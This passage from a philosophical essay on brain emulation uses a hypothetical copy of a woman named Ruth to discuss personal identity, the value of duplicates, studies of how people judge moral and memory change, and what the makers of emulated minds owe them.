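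The analogy shows that it would be rash to rule out a discovery. But biological fatherhood always had observable effects, such as a child's resemblance to one man, and scientists could trace them to a cause. A further fact about continuity could be discovered in the same way only if it also had effects. Parfit described possible evidence for such a fact. If a Japanese woman seemed to remember the life of a Bronze Age warrior, and archaeologists found a bracelet where she remembered burying it, something other than a brain might be carrying memories between lives. He thought there was no good evidence of this kind, and a bare self that affects neither memory nor behaviour could not produce any.

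### What practitioners believe

The survey *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* also asked respondents whether they thought emulation would count as revival. Of the 46 people invited between April and June 2025, 22 replied. The survey asked them to imagine the best possible emulation of themselves or, if they weren't interested in being preserved, to answer as somebody they knew who had signed up.

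| Would it be revival, with continuity of experience? | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect so | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards yes | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean towards no | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect not | 4 | 18% |

The sample is small, and the researchers recruited respondents through a biostasis conference and their own professional networks. They acknowledge that people in the field are probably more optimistic than other scientists. They also suggest separating "mostly" and "fully" in future, since a person who mostly expects to survive may still have serious doubts.

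Philosophers are more evenly divided about a similar case, a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. In a survey the researchers cite, 40.1% of the philosophers who answered considered this death, 35.2% considered it survival, and 7.5% thought there was no fact of the matter.

These figures record opinions, not evidence about what would happen to Ruth. The practitioners know a lot about preserving tissue, but none of them has observed whether anyone's experience continued in a computer, and those who said yes had no measurement that the others lacked. Repeating the survey after the technology existed wouldn't change this. If engineers asked faithful copies of all 22 respondents the same question, about 16 would probably say yes and 5 would say no, whatever had happened to the originals.

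## Whether a copy or a damaged mind is worth less

Ruth's husband may never find out whether the copy feels anything, or whether her experience continues in it, but he still has to decide how to treat it. He pays a company every month to run the copy. His brother tells him to stop, because the program is only a copy and has forgotten half of Ruth's life. His brother gives two separate reasons for thinking the copy is worth less: how it came to exist and what it has lost.

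### Forgeries

A case of art forgery seems to support the first reason. In the 1930s the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren sold a picture of the supper at Emmaus as a lost Vermeer, and a leading expert called it a masterpiece. In 1945 he confessed that he had painted it himself. People then thought much less of the picture, though it looked the same as before.

In *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965), the philosopher Alfred Lessing argues that van Meegeren's forged Vermeer was as beautiful after he confessed as before, but that it lacked originality. Vermeer worked out a new way of painting in the seventeenth century, and van Meegeren used it in the twentieth, when painting that way was no longer an achievement.

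Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968) considers a harder case, an original Rembrandt beside a copy so good that Goodman can't tell them apart by looking. He thinks it still matters which is which, because he may later learn to see a difference, and knowing that the pictures differ gives him a reason to look for it. Van Meegeren's fakes once fooled experts, but now even amateurs can recognise them, because they can compare a new picture with a group of known fakes.

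Goodman's argument gives Ruth's family a reason to keep looking for differences between her and the copy, but it doesn't imply that any difference they find will count against the copy.

Lessing's argument bears on who deserves credit. Ruth practised the piano for fifty years, while the copy could play as soon as it woke up. If the copy isn't Ruth, it can't take credit for her practice. But people don't earn moral status by achieving things. A newborn baby has achieved nothing, and treating it as worth less than a pianist would be wrong.

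More importantly, the comparison with art overlooks that the copy, unlike a painting, may have experiences. If it does, its life can go well or badly for it, no matter who first learned the music it plays.

### Valuing a particular person

Ruth's husband might accept all of this and still say that no copy could replace his wife. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this kind of attachment in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He had used the same pencil eraser for most of his career and didn't want to exchange it for a better one. He called this personal valuing, because it depended on his own history with the eraser. He also described particular valuing, which doesn't depend on a personal connection. For example, people have a reason to keep a fine old building in a town, even if a developer offers to replace it with a slightly finer one. Cohen thought that someone who would always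 accept such an exchange values only the amount of value the building contains, not the building itself.

On Cohen's view, Ruth's death is a loss even if her copy is at least as good as she was in every respect. But his argument applies to any valuable thing that exists, including the copy once it is running. If the copy is valuable in itself, people have a reason to keep it rather than replace it with a fresh copy started from the same file. So Cohen's view also counts against the idea that deleting a backed-up copy is only like damaging property.

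Being irreplaceable to someone is a relation to that person, and those who lack it aren't inferior. Suppose a couple's son dies and they later have a daughter. She can't replace him, and it would be cruel to expect her to, but nobody concludes that she matters less than he did. The husband can likewise grieve for Ruth, refuse to call the copy his wife, and still think it would be wrong to let the company delete it.

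A copy might also be worth less because it is redundant. In *Replication Ethics*, Adrian Kent asks whether running the same conscious life N times is about N times as valuable as running it once, or only about as valuable as a single run. The answer would affect what people choose to create. If every run counts in full, repeating one person's life would be an efficient way to create value, because making N copies from one scan would probably cost less than scanning N different people.

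Kent makes the lives exactly alike by sealing each emulation off from the outside world and giving all of them the same random numbers. Even if repeating such a life added nothing, the copy wouldn't be worth less than the original, because two identical lives running side by side are equally redundant. Ruth's copy remembers her past, but it has its own conversations with her husband and will have its own old age, so it isn't repeating her life.

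### Experiments with duplicates

To test whether young children prefer originals to copies, Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed three- to six-year-olds a machine that seemed to copy any object but was really a conjurer's cabinet. *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008) reports that children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for a toy or blanket they were attached to than for one they merely liked. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of the children wouldn't let the experimenters copy their special object, and most of the others wanted the original back.

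In a second experiment, children often valued a cup or spoon more than its duplicate if they thought it had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. They showed no such preference when the experimenters said only that the object was silver. The duplicates looked the same as the originals, so the children were responding to where the object had been and whose it was, not to a flaw in the duplicate.

Not all adults share this preference. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* compares how much people in the United States and India valued originals and identical duplicates. The percentages below are calculated from the average ratings.

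| Object | Americans: original and duplicate | Indians: original and duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity's sweater | 78.5 and 28.6 (64% lower) | 59.9 and 49.1 (18% lower, which could be chance) |
| Moon rock | 79.8 and 49.0 (39% lower) | 76.0 and 44.0 (42% lower) |

Both groups wanted a rock that had really been on the Moon, but only the Americans clearly cared whether the celebrity had owned that exact sweater. If Ruth's family feels that a duplicate is worth much less than an original, part of that feeling may come from their culture.

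These experiments used objects, and people may judge a duplicated mind differently. *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (2012) describes five studies in which Hood, Bloom and Nathalia Gjersoe appeared to duplicate a live hamster in front of five- and six-year-olds. The children thought the second hamster was more likely to share the first one's physical features than its memories. Scientific American reports that most children expected both hamsters to have the same broken tooth, but about half thought they wouldn't share the same memories. When the experimenters introduced the first hamster by name, about 70% doubted that its mental traits had been duplicated.

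Adults reason similarly. Forstmann and Burgmer (2015), in *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, report eight studies in which people consistently expected a physical duplicate to keep more of the original's physical properties than its mental ones.

This tendency could lead people to assume that Ruth's copy has an empty mind before anyone has tested it. That assumption is odd for a duplicate with an identical brain, unless the mind is separate from the brain. Engineers making an emulation try to copy the processes behind memory and character without the body, so the experiments don't show what people would expect of an emulation. A family that has talked to the copy for a week also has much better evidence about its memories than a child who has just seen a hamster come out of a box.

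### Losing memories and losing morals

The brother's second reason was that the copy has forgotten so much. Several experiments suggest that forgetting affects people's judgments less than philosophers might expect. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) told 148 Americans about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after an accident. Each participant read one version of the story and rated the claim that the patient was still Jim on a scale from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

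| Effect of the surgery | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No mental change | 2.3 |
| Can't recognise objects | 2.7 |
| Loses memories of his own life | 3.7 |
| Loses his desires | 3.7 |
| Loses his moral conscience | 4.8 |

The neutral point was 4, so on average people still leaned towards saying that the patient with amnesia was Jim. The only patient they tended to say was not Jim was the one who had lost his conscience.

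In a second experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and estimated how much the person would change, from 0% to 100%. Moral traits averaged 61%, personality traits 52%, and memories 39%. Estimates for memories varied widely, with 53% for losing cherished memories of time with one's parents and 30% for forgetting how to play the piano. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69%, compared with 19% for celebrities. By these estimates, if Ruth's copy lost her technique but still knew her family, it would seem much the same woman.

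Changes for the better can also make someone seem like a different person. When 79 people imagined meeting an old friend after forty years, they thought that becoming honest would change his true self by 61%, and becoming cruel would change it by 71%. So a copy that was kinder than Ruth might seem like a stranger to her family, even though they would probably enjoy its company more.

All these people were judging imaginary cases, but Strohminger and Nichols then surveyed 248 people, mostly patients' partners, who had a family member with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia, which can damage moral behaviour, or ALS, which mainly affects movement. They rated the patient's symptoms, how much the patient had changed on 30 traits, and how much they felt they still knew who the patient was. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on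 Moral Traits, Not Memory*, people whose relatives had frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest change in identity, and those whose relatives had ALS reported the least. Changes in moral traits explained the difference, with loss of language playing a smaller part, but general decline did not explain it. Amnesia had no measurable effect, according to the abstract of the study, *Neurodegeneration and Identity*.

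This is better evidence about families than a story about Jim, though it comes from relatives' ratings at one time. The patients were also still alive, and a husband who holds the same hand every day may forgive amnesia more easily than a widower talking to a computer.

### What "not the same person" means

The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object that participants in such experiments may be talking only about similarity. People call a friend who has turned cruel "a different person", but they don't think he needs a new passport or no longer owes them money. De Freitas (2018) replies that the simplest interpretation of the findings is that people think moral goodness fundamentally defines a person.

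Lithuanian has separate phrases for being one and the same thing and for being exactly alike. *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) describes a study in which Lithuanian participants were more likely to agree that someone who had lost his memories was the same person after researchers made them aware of this distinction.

As another sign, Everett and colleagues examined whether people felt they owed less to someone who had changed. In their first experiment, 290 Americans each thought of somebody close to them and read that a mad scientist had swapped that person's brain with a stranger's. The swap left both patients' minds unchanged in one version, erased their memories in another, and destroyed their consciences in a third. Participants then learned that there was only enough medicine to save one patient. In the second experiment, another 288 people had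 to decide whether to give up work and care for one of the patients at home. The table shows how many participants rejected both patients.

| What the patients lost | "Neither is my loved one" | Would save neither | Would care for neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 7% | 16% |
| All memories | 32% | 5% | 28% |
| Moral conscience | 40% | 23% | 32% |

The first two columns of figures come from the first experiment, and the last from the second. When asked whom to save, people abandoned a loved one with total amnesia no more often than one who hadn't changed, but they were much more willing to abandon one without a conscience. Everett and colleagues take this as a sign that people consider whether a loved one is still the same person, and not only how similar they are to before.

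A simpler explanation is that participants might be reluctant to save patients like these even if they had no doubt about who they were. In the story, the patients no longer care about anyone and feel nothing when the scientist threatens people they used to love. The second experiment also failed to repeat the first one's main result. People were about equally likely in all three versions to say that neither patient was their loved one, and Everett and colleagues don't know why.

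### Attitudes to uploading

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) asked 952 people about uploading itself, across four studies. In their story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy each neuron's work to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer.

People who valued purity and people more easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned the scientist more. Science fiction fans and people anxious about death approved more. It made no important difference whether the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, or whether his body died.

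Because the story says that the scientist wakes up, these answers measure approval of what he did, not how much people think a copy is worth. They are still a reason to be wary of strong reactions, because sexual disgust has no obvious connection with whether uploading harms anybody. The same caution applies to approval, since being afraid of death doesn't make anyone a better judge of whether uploading avoids it.

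These experiments cannot settle what Ruth's copy is worth, because a widespread belief about worth can be wrong. Many societies have been confident that foreigners or slaves counted for less. The experiments are more useful for predicting how people will treat a copy. The family will probably forgive it for a poor memory but may disown it if a scanning error weakens its conscience, so engineers who care about the copy's future would have to take special care to preserve whatever supports its moral character.

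### Lost capacities and moral status

The brother could say that he is making an argument, not reporting a feeling. He thinks minds matter because of what they can do, so a mind that can do less matters less. Philosophers disagree about whether that follows.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan argues that any being that can give reasons, respond to them and answer for what it does is a person, and that all persons have equal moral status, however well they reason. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan also holds that killing any person is equally wrong. For beings below the threshold of personhood, he thinks the wrongness of killing depends on how strong an interest they have in their own future, and that interest is weaker if little in their minds connects them with that future.

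In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues that a being's moral status rises with mental capacities such as self-awareness and the ability to make complex plans. He thinks that if these capacities give people higher status than mice, it is hard to see why further differences in them should stop counting. To avoid ranking one human being above another, he suggests using only a few broad levels in practice, with all ordinary people on the same one.

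Kagan's question about thresholds is a good one, but ranking minds by ability, as he does, doesn't guarantee that biological minds will rank highest. If engineers gave the copy a far better mind than any human has, it could rank above the brother.

To test these views, suppose that Ruth's copy has lost nearly all memory of her life and can't form new memories. A stroke has done exactly the same to a man called Tom. Both are conscious, and both can follow an argument, enjoy a joke, and feel ashamed of being rude. Some real people are in Tom's position. After a brain infection in 1985, the British musician Clive Wearing could remember new experiences only for moments, yet he could still play the piano and was overjoyed whenever his wife came into the room.

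| What status depends on | Tom | The copy |
|---|---|---|
| Being above a threshold of reasoning and self-awareness | Full status | Full status |
| How developed the being's capacities are, in a few broad levels | Probably full status | Probably full status |
| Belonging to the human species | Full status | No status on this basis |

Tom and the copy can both reason, so both are above Buchanan's threshold. On a graded view, being unable to make long-term plans might lower the copy's moral status, but it would have to lower Tom's equally. If the loss were so severe that neither could reason or recognise themselves from one minute to the next, McMahan's view would give both weaker protection. He accepts that some human beings are in this position, which many people regard as a strong objection to his view.

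Kagan also suggests that what a being could have been may matter. Tom would have a normal memory if he hadn't had a stroke, and so would the copy if the software hadn't missed so many synapses. What a being could still become may matter too. The copy might have an advantage there, because engineers who kept the images of Ruth's brain could run the reconstruction again and restore some of her memories, which nobody can do for Tom.

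Only the last row of the table separates them. It protects human beings whatever they have lost, but it does so by treating species membership as important in itself. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's two principles rule out that kind of distinction, because they hold that neither substrate nor origin affects moral status by itself.

They support the principle about origin by pointing out that people don't think less of a child for being conceived in a laboratory. Even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would matter as much as any other.

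If both principles are right, the brother can't treat the copy's amnesia as worse than Tom's. He could still argue that the copy isn't conscious, but the missing memories aren't evidence for that.

### What the makers owe

Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that the makers of an artificial mind have special duties to it, as parents do to their children. The engineers made the copy and know how to repair it, so they owe it more than a stranger does.

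Researchers have duties to emulations even before they copy a human. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposes that researchers assume an emulation may have any mental property the original had, and treat it accordingly. If it would be wrong to hurt a mouse in some way, they should avoid doing the same to an emulated mouse. Some of this would be easy, because researchers could give a virtual animal a perfect painkiller with no side effects. The rule matters for any programme that first tests its copying method on dozens of mice, since the failed early emulations could be in distress.

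Scanning people also raises the problem of consent. Ruth can accept the risk of a bad scan for herself, but the copy has to live with the result. If the copy is Ruth, she took the risk knowingly, but if it is somebody else, she accepted the risk on that person's behalf, as parents do when they decide to have a child.

Linssen and Koene want clear rules on who is liable when a copy is defective from the start, and when running it at too low a fidelity damages it. The second case is easier because the copy already exists, the operator makes it worse off, and it can complain on its own behalf whether or not it is Ruth.

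A defect present from the start raises what Parfit called the non-identity problem if the copy is a new person and a more careful scan would have produced someone else. The careless scan then didn't make this copy worse off, because otherwise it wouldn't have existed. The company might say that the copy has nothing to complain about as long as its life is worth living. But this defence covers only the copy's creation. If the engineers can restore the missing memories and don't, they are leaving an existing person with a treatable injury. The defence also fails if the copy is Ruth, because the company has then injured its own customer.

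Linssen and Koene fear that cheap emulations could cause mental disorders that don't occur in nature, and they propose a legal minimum of fidelity. The law would need careful wording. If it only banned running a copy below the standard, a company could comply by switching off every damaged copy it had made. The law should instead require the company to repair such a copy or, if nobody can repair it yet and the copy agrees, to pause it and store it safely.

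The copy also needs a way to leave a bad operator. Linssen and Koene point out that it might be unable to move if its model works only on one company's hardware. They suggest letting emulated people own the hardware they run on, much as people own their bodies. Ruth's copy would then be in a stronger position than if it depended on her husband to pay the bill.

### Two ways to be wrong

The family could wrongly dismiss a person as a defective copy, or wrongly believe that Ruth has survived as a copy that experiences nothing.

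If they wrongly dismiss the copy, it suffers nearly all the harm. The company might delete it, run it cheaply, or leave it in pain, and treat its protests as faulty output. If the copy is Ruth, she also loses the future she gave up her last months for. Her family would lose her too, perhaps without ever knowing it.

If they wrongly accept a hollow copy, the program loses nothing, because nothing can go badly for it. But Ruth's husband spends his savings on it and may put off grieving, and her daughter might have to wait for an inheritance that a court has left under the copy's control. Strangers could be harmed most, because healthy people who hear that Ruth survived could sign up for destructive scans and lose decades of life.

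A rough calculation shows how to weigh the two mistakes. Let p be the husband's confidence that the copy is a conscious person, D the harm of wrongly dismissing it, and A the harm of wrongly accepting it. He should protect the copy if p × D is greater than (1 − p) × A, which is the same as

**p > A / (A + D)**

If wrongly deleting a person is nine times as bad as wrongly paying to run an empty program, whoever decides whether to delete a copy should protect it if they are more than 10% confident that it is conscious. The ratio is invented, and people would disagree about it. The rule also becomes very demanding if copies are cheap, because anyone could start a million of them and claim resources for each.

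The threshold also depends on the decision. The healthy woman of 40 who would give up 40 years of life for a copy that will run for 100 needed to be more than 40% confident that her experience would continue. Suppose that she and Ruth's husband are both 20% confident that such copies are conscious. She can't be more confident than that of her own continuity, since a copy without experience can't continue hers, so she should refuse the scan. Even at the same 20% confidence, he should keep paying the bill to protect the copy, which he can do without claiming that Ruth survived.

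Companies have financial reasons to encourage both mistakes. A firm that sells scans profits if people believe they will survive as copies, and a firm that has to keep old copies running saves money if a court decides that they are only damaged files. The same firm might tell Ruth before the scan that she will wake up in the computer, then tell her husband, when he stops paying, that the copy was never a person.
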